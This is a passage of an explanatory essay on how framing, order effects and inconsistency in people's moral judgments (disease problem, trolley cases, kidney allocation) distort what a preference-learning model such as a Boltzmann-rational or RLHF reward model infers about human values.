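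Part of this correlation may be circular. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones, so changing answers on a comparison would itself have pulled the estimated scores of its two options closer together. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights from the other comparisons, and again found more instability when the scores were close.

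Haste doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people took a median of eight seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and six over answers that matched it. The amount of information doesn't explain the inconsistency either, since one of the easy comparisons differed in all five features, as the hard ones did.

Noise doesn't have to be equally common across comparisons, and the Boltzmann-rational likelihood predicts that people will change their answers more often when the options are close. Keswani and colleagues' evidence that instability is not just "random noise" is that it depends on how difficult people find a comparison, how many features they consider and how long they deliberate, but noise can vary too. Average stability of about 99.3% on the easy comparisons and 87% on the hard ones corresponds to log-odds of roughly 5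 and 1.9.

Changes would also be concentrated in hard cases if the presentation pushed people in a particular direction. In Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel's experiment, order shifted verdicts on Switch by about 1.5 on the log-odds scale. A shift of that size against a person's usual choice would lower the probability of that choice from 87% to about 59% in a hard comparison, but only from 99.3% to about 97% in an easy one. The concentration of changes in hard cases is therefore good evidence that closeness matters, but it does little to show that the changes have no preferred direction.

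### Changes in a person's decision rule

The Boltzmann-rational likelihood treats people's values as fixed but allows for mistakes in applying them. If someone's priorities change between Monday and Thursday, their Monday answers will predict each other better than they predict the Thursday answers.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for such changes by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on about 80% of pairs, compared with about 74% for models of different people. As a benchmark, the researchers simulated participants who applied a fixed rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer and using other features to break ties. Predictions from models fitted to different sessions of these simulated participants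 matched about 88% of the time. The researchers take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people change their rules.

However, the simulated participants never made mistakes. A real person with fixed priorities who made some random errors would also produce models that agree less than 88% of the time, especially with at most 60 answers to fit each one. A fairer benchmark would simulate people who apply a fixed rule but answer inconsistently as often as the real participants did. The small gap between 80% and 74% is also less surprising because the comparison between different people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, which contained less error.

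Keswani and colleagues have better evidence that the variation is not just random noise. Models of the same person agreed less when more time had passed between sessions, whereas random noise would make any two sessions equally different. The correlation was weak (−0.12) and pooled across participants, so people who left longer gaps may simply have been less consistent. A second test looked at the 153 people who were less stable than average in both their answers and their fitted models. For them, a model trained on one session became less accurate as they went on to answer more questions, whereas noise around fixed values would have kept the error rate level. This trend was clear for three of the four sessions used for training and borderline for the other.

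Another of their measures is less convincing. They found that this unstable group's "model shift" rose steeply over the sessions. But they calculate the shift as a running total of squared changes in each feature's importance from one session to the next, and such a total can never fall. It would rise even for someone whose priorities were fixed, if their answers were noisy.

The more stable participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and simplifying the task. Keswani and colleagues point out that you can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

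A learner that assumes fixed values will make different errors depending on how people's rules change. If the rules drift in different directions, the changes may cancel out across a large group, but the learner will be overconfident about each individual. Sixty answers from one afternoon all reflect whatever rule the person was using that afternoon, so they are not 60 independent pieces of evidence about lasting values. If most people simplify their rules as they go, a question's position in the series predictably affects its answer, and adding more people won't remove the effect.

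These changes make prediction harder. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network version of the Bradley–Terry model on some of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for people who were stable on both measures.

### Measuring noise and shift in the same people

To separate noise from shift, researchers need to ask each person about each version at least twice. Let *p* be one person's chance of choosing the sure programme in the gain version and *q* the same person's chance in the loss version. If the answers don't influence each other, they will differ with the following probabilities:

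- two answers to the gain version: 2*p*(1 − *p*)
- two answers to the loss version: 2*q*(1 − *q*)
- one answer to each version: *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Subtracting the average of the two same-version probabilities from the mixed one leaves (*p* − *q*)², the square of that person's shift. The average of this square over everyone measures how strongly the frame affects individuals, with the noise removed. The table applies this measure to three imaginary populations that would all produce the original 72% and 22%.

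| Population | Answers differ, same version | Answers differ, both versions | Excess due to the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 72% chance of choosing the sure programme in the gain version and 22% in the loss version | 37% | 62% | 25 points |
| 50% always follow the frame, 22% always choose the sure programme, 28% always gamble | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 72% always follow the frame, 22% always do the opposite, 6% always gamble | 0% | 94% | 94 points |

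A single frame offset would describe the first population well, but it would be wrong for almost everyone in the second, because the frame has a very large effect on half of the people and none on the other half.

The intervals between questions should be the same on average for every kind of pair. If a week separates the two gain versions but only an hour separates a gain version from a loss version, any drift in people's priorities will look like noise and hide some of the framing effect. Including both short and long intervals would help to measure the drift, since disagreement due to drift, unlike disagreement due to noise, should grow with time.

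The hardest problem is that people remember their earlier answers. Some repeat them, which makes their judgments look more stable than they are. Others make their answers to equivalent versions match, as many did in *Fallible but improvable*, and this hides part of the framing effect. To make earlier answers harder to recall, researchers can change the names and numbers and put other questions in between, as long as the changes don't make the case harder or easier.

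The kidney studies already have some of the necessary data. Because the patients swapped sides at random, a participant's habit of favouring the patient on the left would look like random wavering and add to their measured instability. Sorting the repeated answers by patient position would show how much of the instability comes from this habit.

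## Whether the shifts are errors or reasonable responses

The rate at which people change their verdicts does not show whether they are making mistakes. Someone who answers differently under two descriptions may be reacting to something irrelevant, or may have understood the descriptions to mean different things.

### The argument from inconsistency

Sinnott-Armstrong's 2008 argument against relying on moral intuitions treats the shifts as errors. His targets are moral intuitionists, who hold that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. With a step about inconsistency that Demaree-Cotton supplies, the argument runs as follows:

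1. If two descriptions of an act differ in nothing that matters morally, the same verdict is true under both.
2. People call an act wrong under one such description and not wrong under the other.
3. At least one of these verdicts is therefore false.
4. A way of forming beliefs that produces such pairs is unreliable in those circumstances.
5. People ought to know this, so they need independent support before they trust the verdicts.

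The argument does not show which verdict is false. If 72% choose the sure programme under one wording and 22% under the other, the argument gives no reason to prefer either figure or their average.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the link between unreliability and justification but objects to step 4. Few philosophers demand perfect reliability, because even eyesight would fail that test. She argues that justification depends on how likely the description is to decide the verdict. She points out that Sinnott-Armstrong calls the probability of error large without estimating it, and she estimates it at about a fifth.

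Demaree-Cotton also notes that this risk differs between answers. In the disease problem, 72 of every 100 people choose the sure programme in the gain version. If nobody moves against the frame, 22 of those 72 would also choose it in the loss version, so the wording decided the other 50 answers, or 69% of the 72. The 28 who gamble in the gain version would gamble in either version. An answer that goes against the wording is therefore better evidence of what the person thinks. She sets this aside because people outside the laboratory seldom know which frame they are under, but that information is available to a value learner that has the questionnaire.

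Hardly anyone disputes step 1. The dispute is over whether the descriptions used in experiments really differ in nothing that matters.

### Whether "200 people" means exactly 200

The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the sure programme would save more people in the gain version than in the loss version, as the research blog Data Colada explains.

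Suppose that readers expect the true number to exceed the stated one by 50 on average. They then expect the sure programme to save 250 people in the gain version, but only 150 in the loss version, where they expect 450 deaths. The gamble saves 200 on average in both versions, and readers cannot adjust its numbers in the same way because it saves either everybody or nobody. A reader who only wants to save as many people as possible should choose the sure programme in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version, as most people do.

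On this account, the wording changes people's beliefs about the programmes but not their values, so the account needs neither prospect theory nor a frame offset. The sure programme is 50 lives better in the gain version and 50 lives worse in the loss version. If β is set so that the Boltzmann-rational likelihood gives 72% for the sure programme in the gain version, it gives 28% in the loss version, not far from the observed 22%.

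In one of Mandel's experiments, the usual framing effect appeared among participants who took the number as a minimum but not among those who took it as exact. That fits his account, although the two groups may also differ in other ways that affect their choices.

The text of the problem gives less support to the "at least" reading. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, adapted the problem from Tversky and Kahneman and told participants to assume that the figures were "the exact scientific estimate". A reader who still allows for extra survivors has overlooked that instruction. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, questions whether the "at least" reading makes the answers rational, even if it helps to explain them.

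DeKay's complete descriptions also test the "at least" reading. If 200 of the 600 people will be saved and 400 will not, neither number can be a minimum, because together they account for everybody. With these descriptions, the gap between the versions fell from about 24 percentage points to 10. The "at least" reading might therefore explain up to 14 of the 24 points in that experiment, but it probably explains fewer, since completing the descriptions also removes the effect of mentioning only the good or only the bad outcome.

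Schwitzgebel and Cushman also reply that if the words themselves imply a minimum, they should imply it just as strongly when the problem comes second. But when academics had already answered a similar problem in the opposite wording, their answers were closer to an even split. This isn't decisive, because they may still have read the second problem as implying a minimum but wanted to be consistent with their first answer.

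Schwitzgebel and Cushman's evidence about expertise is harder to reconcile with the view that the shifts are reasonable. Of the philosophers, 62% said they were familiar with framing effects and loss aversion, and most of these people presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact. Their answers shifted about as much as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still allow that some other interpretation might make the answers rational.

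### What the choice of words tells the reader

Two descriptions can be true in exactly the same circumstances and still give a listener different information, because speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call descriptions information-equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. They argue that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only when the descriptions are equivalent in this stricter sense.

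Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of minced beef, which people rate more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". The first label may suggest that this beef is leaner than usual, and the second may suggest that it is fattier than usual. A shopper who doesn't know the normal figure learns something from either label.

The same inference is possible with a rescue programme. Suppose that officials who think well of a programme describe it by its survivors 80% of the time, officials who think badly of it do so 40% of the time, and both otherwise describe it by its deaths. A listener who initially thinks the two opinions equally likely should put the chance that the official's opinion is favourable at 67% after hearing about survivors (0.8 / 1.2) and at 25% after hearing about deaths (0.2 / 0.8). If the official knows more than the listener, the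 listener can reasonably favour the programme more after hearing about survivors.

In an experiment, however, participants see a wording chosen at random, so it carries no such information. They may be applying a habit that works well in conversation but not in the experiment. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes an error, which breaks a rule of rationality in the laboratory, from a mistake, which leads to poor results in ordinary life. People can make such errors without being prone to mistakes.

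The answers to the second problem in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, which count against Mandel's reading, fit this account fairly well. Someone who has seen one problem worded in terms of survivors and the next in terms of deaths has some reason to think the questioner is varying the wording on purpose. The wording then gives little information about the programme, so its influence should shrink, as it did. But philosophers familiar with framing experiments should have suspected this from the start, and the wording of the first problem affected them as much as it did others.

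It also matters whether the wording conveys information about the facts or about the questioner's opinion. In the disease problem, a favourable description might suggest that a programme has advantages the text doesn't mention. In Switch, respondents already know that five people will live and one will die, so a question about "killing the one" can add little about the facts and at most hints at what the questioner thinks of the act. A respondent who defers to that opinion may be behaving sensibly, but the answer is then partly evidence of the questioner's values.

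### Earlier cases as reasons

Order effects raise a similar issue, since a person who judges Switch after Push has already thought about a case that a person who starts with Switch has not. Philosophers deliberately use cases this way to persuade readers to give up a principle.

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether a single case can lead ordinary people to revise a moral belief. In their case, Transplant, the only way to save five patients is to take the organs of another person, who dies. Nearly everyone rejects doing this. Participants judged six short stories, and for one group the last was Transplant. They then rated several statements, including one that in matters of life and death people should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". They answered on an unmarked slider, which made it hard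 to remember and repeat an exact rating.

People who had just judged Transplant agreed with the statement less than the control group did (*d* = 0.79). The difference was still there about six hours later (*d* = 0.59), which makes a passing mood an unlikely cause. Only 67 of the 195 participants came back for the later session, but their initial ratings were similar to those of the participants who dropped out.

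In a second experiment, some people rated the statement only after the delay, so they had no earlier rating to stay consistent with. Agreement was again lower after Transplant. If we picked two of these people at random, one from the control group and one from the Transplant group, the one from the control group would have the higher rating about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

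Horne and colleagues think that participants noticed a conflict between their verdict and the principle, and became less confident in the principle. They also mention that some participants may not have thought of killing when they read "whatever means necessary". For those participants, Transplant would have clarified the statement without changing their values, and the later rating would be more accurate. Neither explanation guarantees that the new belief is better, since a misleading example can also leave a lasting impression.

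Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish two kinds of order effect. In an updating effect, a person's verdict changes because they have considered something new. In a genuine ordering effect, people consider the same things but reach different conclusions because the order differed. Horne and Livengood argue that an updating effect alone is no reason to think a judgment is unreliable.

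By this standard, the usual comparison in trolley experiments is a poor test of whether order effects are errors, because people who judge Switch first have not yet read Push, while people who judge it second have. A better test would ask everyone to rate Switch again after reading both cases. If the original difference was due only to learning from Push, the two groups' ratings should then agree.

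The questions about principles in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies come closer to such a test, because participants answered them after seeing all the cases. In 2012, order affected whether philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, but in 2015 it did not. Among non-philosophers in 2015, 51% endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 58% when it came second. That difference was barely significant, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman had no explanation for it, although they had found the same thing in 2012. The evidence that earlier cases change later verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that order changes the views people hold after seeing all the cases.

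Learning could explain why a novice approves less of Switch after Push. Push draws attention to the fact that the bystander causes the death of someone who was in no danger, and this is equally true in Switch.

Learning explains the philosophers' verdicts less well. People who have known both cases for years can learn little by rereading Push, yet the philosophers shifted as much as the novices did. Even philosophers who said they already held a stable view shifted, and they had presumably considered any argument that Push might have reminded them of. An earlier case also cannot explain the effect of loss and gain wording on the first problem a person sees.

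### Asking which features matter

Some intuitionists don't rely on verdicts about whole cases. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people can see directly that breaking a promise counts against an act and that saving a life counts for it, but that they never know for certain what they ought to do once all such facts are weighed. Philip Stratton-Lake, who defends this view, predicted in 2014 that order and framing would not change people's judgments about which facts count. He argued that it is hard to imagine anyone denying that the man's death counts against pushing him, whatever they think of the act overall.

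Andow tested the prediction in experiments with British participants, who rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed with statements of this kind. It made no detectable difference whether the story was about "you" or someone called Abigail. In the disease problem, 66% chose the sure programme in the gain version and 20% in the loss version, but only one of the four ratings of relevance changed clearly. People agreed more strongly that the fate of the 400 counted against the sure programme when the statement said they would die (5.18) than when it said they would not be saved (4.34).

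Order had more influence. The table shows how many people agreed that saving the five counts in favour of acting in Switch. It includes a later study, *Intuitions about moral relevance* (Dabbagh, 2021), which repeated two of Andow's experiments, one of them on order, and added a new version of the question to each.

| Form of the question | Switch first | Switch after Push |
|---|---|---|
| Andow: "counts in favour" | 82% | 69% |
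| Andow: the same, regardless of whether the act is permissible | 90% | 78% |
| Andow: "at least one moral reason in favour" | 93% | 75% |
| Dabbagh: Andow's first wording | 91% | 62% |
| Dabbagh: expanded question | 95% | 93% |

Andow concludes that the effects on judgments of relevance are minor and that critics of intuitionism now have to show otherwise. His own figures make it hard to accept that the effect of order is minor. The average rating fell from 5.06 to 4.18 when Push came first under the third wording, which he regarded as the least ambiguous. That is a *d* of about 0.70, at least as large as the 0.62 that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found for verdicts on Switch itself.

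Andow also found more disagreement than Ross's followers would expect. In his first two experiments, about a quarter of participants did not agree that causing an innocent person's death counts against an act. In one of these experiments, participants rated both trolley cases, and 17% accepted that the death counted against acting in one case but not the other.

Dabbagh suspected that many of these people had misread the question. Someone who opposes pushing will disagree if they read "counts in favour" as "this is what she should do", however much they value the five lives. He therefore first asked participants what the person should do, and then asked about each consequence, "evaluated on its own". He also gave them an explanation with a practice example, and replaced the six-point scale with "agree" and "disagree".

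Across all the statements in the order experiment, agreement rose from 66% to 87%, about the same as the share of participants who correctly worked out which of three people was the shortest. The proportion of inconsistent pairs of answers fell from 26% to 12%, and the order effect disappeared.

The new question made the answers more stable, beyond what could be explained by nearly everyone agreeing and leaving little room for change. With Andow's wording, putting Push first lowered agreement from 91% to 62%, a shift of about 1.8 on the log-odds scale. The same shift from 95% would have left agreement at about 75%, but Dabbagh found 93%. Because the new question had only two options, however, it could not detect people who still agreed but less strongly.

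It is less clear which change made the difference, because Dabbagh made several at once. In the new statements, Dabbagh also described the death as "a negative aspect" of the act before asking whether the death counted against the act, which may have encouraged some participants to agree. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the order effect in Andow's experiments came from how people interpreted the question.

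Such stable answers are of limited use to a value learner. Nearly everyone agrees that the one death counts against diverting the trolley and the five rescues count in favour, even people who disagree about whether to divert it. To predict or evaluate a verdict, the learner also needs the weight of each fact, and order may well affect those weights.

### What a shift means for a learner

Suppose the log-odds of choosing the sure programme are β(*v* + *s*) in the gain version and β(*v* − *s*) in the loss version. The term *s* could stand for the extra survivors that readers expect, a hint they take from the speaker, or an influence that has nothing to do with the programmes. All three explanations predict the same choices, so no amount of choice data could show which is right.

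In the original experiment, an average of 47% of people chose the sure programme across the two versions. If the wording pushed people equally hard in opposite directions, this average is a fair estimate of their preferences, and they are close to indifferent between the programmes. If people instead took the numbers as minimums, most people in both groups chose the programme they expected to save more lives. A learner that averaged the answers would then wrongly infer that people hardly cared which programme they got, when they cared a great deal and had different beliefs about the facts.

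In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, the Switch case got an average badness rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The 4.2 is the better guide to people's values if they learned something from the earlier case, while the 3.2 is better if the earlier case merely pulled their answer towards the one they had given there. Showing each order equally often and averaging gives 3.7, which is not the best estimate under either explanation.

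The learner needs other kinds of answers to tell the explanations apart. Researchers could ask respondents how many survivors they expect from each programme, to find out whether they read the numbers as minimums. They could tell some respondents that a coin toss chose the wording, so that those respondents have no reason to infer anything from it. For order effects, they could ask about Switch again after everyone has judged both cases, and ask people whose rating has changed which rating they now stand by.

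## What a learner infers when it mistakes a shift for noise

The Boltzmann-rational likelihood has no term for how a question is presented, so a learner that uses it must attribute any shift caused by the wording to people's values. A short calculation shows how large this error can be and why more answers don't correct it.

### Adding a frame offset to the likelihood

With β set at 1, the log-odds of one answer over the other are simply *v*. To represent the effect of the wording, we can add a frame offset:

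log-odds = *v* + *mf*

Here *f* is +1 for one wording and −1 for the other, and *m* is the size of the wording's effect. Suppose a learner does not account for *m* and sees only answers to the first wording. It estimates *v* by finding the value that best matches the share of people who gave each answer. As answers accumulate, this share stabilizes and the estimate converges on *v* + *m*. The learner cannot detect the error from these answers, because people who had a true value of *v* + *m* and were unaffected by the wording would answer in exactly the same way.

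Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study of philosophers provides realistic numbers. On the first disease-type question they answered, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky programme when the wording described deaths, and 32% did when it described lives saved. The log-odds are 1.32 and −0.75. If the two wordings shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, *v* is the midpoint, 0.29, and *m* is half the difference between the two log-odds, 1.04. The table shows what a learner would estimate from one wording alone, with 95% confidence intervals, if the percentages stayed the same as the sample grew.

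| Number of answers | Deaths wording only | Lives-saved wording only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.32 ± 0.48 | −0.75 ± 0.42 |
| 400 | 1.32 ± 0.24 | −0.75 ± 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 1.32 ± 0.05 | −0.75 ± 0.04 |

One learner infers with near certainty that philosophers favour gambling with lives, and the other that they oppose it. With the deaths wording, the interval excludes 0.29 after about 22 answers. If the learner starts by assigning 0.29 and 1.32 equal probability, after 100 answers it will typically assign 1.32 about 42,000 times the probability of 0.29.

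Real data may contain both wordings in unequal numbers. If 80% of the questions described deaths, about 70% of the answers would favour the risky programme and the estimate would be 0.83. With equal numbers, the estimate would be 0.22, slightly closer to zero than 0.29, because averaging percentages is not the same as averaging log-odds. The gap grows when preferences are stronger. If *v* were 2, a learner that ignored the wording would estimate 1.65 from an equal mixture.

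The calculation also applies to the usual method of training language models on human preferences, in which people choose between pairs of responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this method's formula as a binary logit, a standard economic model of choices between two options. Nobody observes the true reward, so the model's reward is fitted to the preferences people express. If the wording shifts those preferences, the fitted reward includes the shift.

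### What the midpoint leaves open

The midpoint of 0.29 is what philosophers think only if the two wordings push them equally hard in opposite directions. If only the deaths wording pushes them, *v* is −0.75 and the push is 2.08. If only the lives-saved wording does, *v* is 1.32. Two percentages are not enough to determine a value and two separate pushes.

The percentages also combine people who differ. Suppose half of the philosophers have a *v* of 2.41 and the other half −1.59, and the wording shifts everyone equally. *m* would then have to be about 1.96 to produce the observed 79% and 32%, which is almost twice the estimate from the group percentages. Many people in this population have firm views, so it takes a larger shift to change the same number of answers.

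More answers of the same kind may not reveal which population is the real one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when annotators differ, choices between pairs do not identify how preferences are distributed among them. Identifying that distribution requires rankings of three or more responses. For questions with only two possible answers, asking each person repeatedly would help separate people who waver from people who disagree.

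### Counting the same evidence more than once

Order effects can cause another fault even if they leave the average verdict unchanged. When one answer influences the next, ten answers from one person contain less information than ten answers from ten people. If every pair of a person's answers has a correlation of ρ, then *k* answers are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten answers and a correlation of 0.2, this is 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6, so each answer is worth about 36% of an independent one. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and lasting differences between people would also contribute to any real correlation.

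A learner that multiplies the probabilities of all ten answers treats the evidence as 2.8 times stronger than it is. If the evidence justified odds of 20 to 1, the learner would arrive at roughly 4,400 to 1. If 1,000 people give ten answers each, the learner counts 10,000 answers, but they carry only as much evidence as about 3,600 independent ones, so the ±0.05 in the table should be about ±0.08.

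Each additional question to the same person adds less information. If one person's answers have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, even an unlimited number of them provides only as much information as five independent answers. Asking more people adds independent evidence, but it doesn't remove a frame offset, which would affect the new people too.

### When one verdict moves more than another

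In the trolley cases, presentation order shifts judgments of Switch much more than judgments of Push, so it changes the difference a learner infers between them. If order shifted every case equally, a learner might misjudge which acts people find permissible, but it would still rank the acts correctly and infer the right differences between them. The table converts approval rates from Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel's experiment into log-odds.

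| | Sequence starting with Switch | Sequence starting with Push |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 68% (0.75) | 32% (−0.75) |
| Push | 24% (−1.15) | 20% (−1.39) |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.91 | 0.63 |

A learner would treat the difference as the weight people give to whatever distinguishes the two cases morally, such as using a person's death as a means. If it trained only on people who started with Push, its estimate of that weight would be a third of what it would be if it trained only on people who started with Switch. These figures are rough, with 25 people in each order, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger study also found a larger gap between the average ratings of Push and Switch when Switch came first (about 2.0 points) than when Push did (1.3).

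*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) gives a general account of this problem for language models that stand in for human judges. A judge's bias distorts what the learner infers to the extent that the bias correlates with the features the learner uses to predict value. In a questionnaire that always puts Push first, the extra harshness falls on the case where the death is a side effect, so it correlates with the distinction the learner is trying to weigh.

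### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function, a score for each possible outcome, from behaviour. Misspecification is the gap between how a learner assumes people behave and how they actually behave. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved which gaps the standard models tolerate when the learner has unlimited data.

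If the learner only has to find the best course of action, the Boltzmann-rational model succeeds as long as people choose the best option more often than any other in every situation, whatever pattern their mistakes otherwise follow. With two answers, the majority has to be right. A change of wording is therefore harmless if it only makes the majority larger or smaller. In the offset model, this means that *m* is smaller than the size of *v*.

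DeKay's respondents meet this condition if they truly prefer the sure option, since most of them chose it under both standard wordings. The philosophers can't meet it under both wordings, because the majority choice changed from one to the other.

Often a learner must also know how much each question matters. For example, a hospital that can follow people's wishes on only one of two policies needs to know which wish is stronger. Skalse and Abate show that if the learner must rank all courses of action correctly, the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong only about β. A wrong β multiplies every *v* by the same positive number, which preserves the ranking. A frame offset adds to *v* instead, so it can change the sign, as from 0.29 to −0.75, which no positive β could do.

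To apply these theorems, a designer has to decide whether two wordings of a question count as one situation or two. If the learner treats them as one, it estimates a mixture that depends on how often each wording occurred. If it treats them as two, it can fit both sets of answers perfectly, but only by assigning the same 200 survivors a higher value under one description than under the other.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that it ranks all policies the same way as the true one. They proved that for the Boltzmann-rational model, and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, even an arbitrarily small discrepancy in behaviour can produce an error close to 1.

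A choice between two options shows how this can happen. If *v* is 0.01, people choose the first option 50.25% of the time, and if *v* is −0.01, they choose it 49.75% of the time. These opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour, so a shift of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the learner's conclusion. The theorem describes the worst case, and a small shift can't make the learner infer the opposite of a strong preference. But researchers often choose moral dilemmas because the considerations are closely balanced, so cases where a small shift can reverse the conclusion are not rare in this kind of data.

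Another theorem in the 2024 paper shows that if the learner is even slightly wrong about what people believe their choices will lead to, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which the two reward functions have almost nothing in common. The theorem would apply if readers took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 while the learner assumed they expected exactly 200. The learner would then be wrong about their beliefs, and even a small error about beliefs could lead to a large error about values.

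In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) also found that small biases can cause errors of any size in the inferred reward if the biases are chosen to do as much damage as possible. Their more hopeful result was a set of conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions is hard to interpret, and that Hong and Bhatia's measure of distance can count opposite preferences as close together.

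The offset calculation partly supports both sides. The error in *v* equals the part of the offset that the learner leaves out, so modeling the wording better shrinks the error proportionally, as Hong and Bhatia would hope. But an error of 1.04 is large compared with a *v* of 0.29, so the learner can still get the direction of the preference wrong.

### Simulated people with other biases

Researchers can't check a learner's inferences against a real person's true values, so they simulate people whose values and biases they have chosen. In *Human irrationality*, a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, the simulated people moved around small random worlds, and the learner had to infer which of 64 reward functions they were following. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, while others were too optimistic or overestimated their control over events.

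When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rational errors, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. In one example, a person goes to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. The learner assumes the person saw both and infers that the better one can't be worth much more.

Part of the damage may have come from Chan and colleagues setting β at 10, which assumes few mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues later found that overestimating β is especially harmful. But the philosophers' answers can mislead a learner in the same way even with β at 1. If *v* is really 0.29, a learner given unlimited answers in either wording would be off by 1.04, while one that used none of the answers and estimated zero would be off by 0.29.

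None of the biases in the simulations depended on how an outcome was described, so the simulations did not include loss-or-gain framing. One bias came from prospect theory, but the simulated people always measured gains and losses from zero, whereas the wording of the disease problem is supposed to move that reference point.

More surprisingly, the study found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one if the learner has the right model of the bias. Every type of bias except the one from prospect theory improved learning at some strength. In the driving simulation, for instance, rational drivers behaved alike whether or not they cared a lot about speed, but short-sighted drivers who cared a lot tried to overtake.

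A known frame offset could help in a similar way. If *v* is 2, about 88% of people give the favoured answer, and with so lopsided a split it is hard to tell a strong preference from a very strong one. A wording that pushes against the preference by 1.04 lowers the share to 72%. Each answer then gives about 1.9 times as much information about *v*, as long as the learner knows the offset *m* exactly.

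In many of the simulations, knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was better than assuming Boltzmann-rational errors. With framing, the learner also needs to know the direction. Suppose the true offset is 1.04 and the designer assumes 0.8. Correcting for it reduces the error from 1.04 to 0.24, but if the designer has the direction wrong, the error rises to 1.84. A designer could easily get the direction wrong on a new question, since DeKay reversed the usual framing effect by changing only which outcomes the descriptions mentioned.

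### Adjusting the reliability parameter

A designer who can't model a bias might try to compensate for it by estimating β from data. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in 2022 with simulated people navigating a grid. The researchers first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback about known goals, then inferred an unknown goal from five more. Compared with a fixed β of 1, the fitted β led to better decisions when the simulated people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense rewards. Fitting β made no difference when they were too optimistic or pessimistic. Even where fitting helped, a learner with an exact model of the bias often did much better.

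Fitting β failed for optimism partly because the best value varied between goals, so an estimate from one goal did not carry over to another. Framing would cause a similar problem. If we knew that *v* was 0.29, the philosophers' answers to the deaths wording would imply a β of about 4.6, but the best fit to their answers to the lives-saved wording would be a β of 0, which treats the answers as coin tosses.

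Calibrating on easy questions wouldn't reveal the problem either. With a *v* of 5, an offset of 1.04 puts the share of correct answers at 98.1% or 99.8%, depending on its direction. The learner would conclude that β was close to 1 and then use that estimate for difficult dilemmas, where the same offset can reverse the majority.

A low β at least makes the learner cautious, and Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on that side. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong β does no harm, because the proof assumes unlimited data and covers only whether the final ranking is right. With five pieces of feedback, a β that is too high can lead to a confident and wrong choice. A moderately low β only delays the learner's certainty if it has thousands of answers in one wording.

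Ghosal and colleagues also tried their method on seven real people. The method improved learning from demonstrations, where slippery controls caused many mistakes, but not from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how people turn goals into actions, instead of choosing a model of the bias in advance. Their simulated people moved through mazes with seven good or bad squares. Some were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping, and some also made random errors. The table shows the average share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by pursuing the values each learner inferred.

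| Learner | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people always act optimally | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational errors | 79.7% |
| Learned the bias, starting from near-optimal behaviour | 86.4% |
| Learned the bias from 7,000 examples with known goals | 89.5% |

Learning the bias helped, but the neural network planned poorly. When the simulated people had no bias, an exact planning method earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the network that learned from known goals earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their network dates from 2019, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

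The method's assumptions are harder to replace. When Shah and colleagues removed both the known goals and the near-optimal starting point, the learner earned less than 3% of the maximum reward. It could no longer distinguish a person who pursued something from one who tried to avoid it and always failed.

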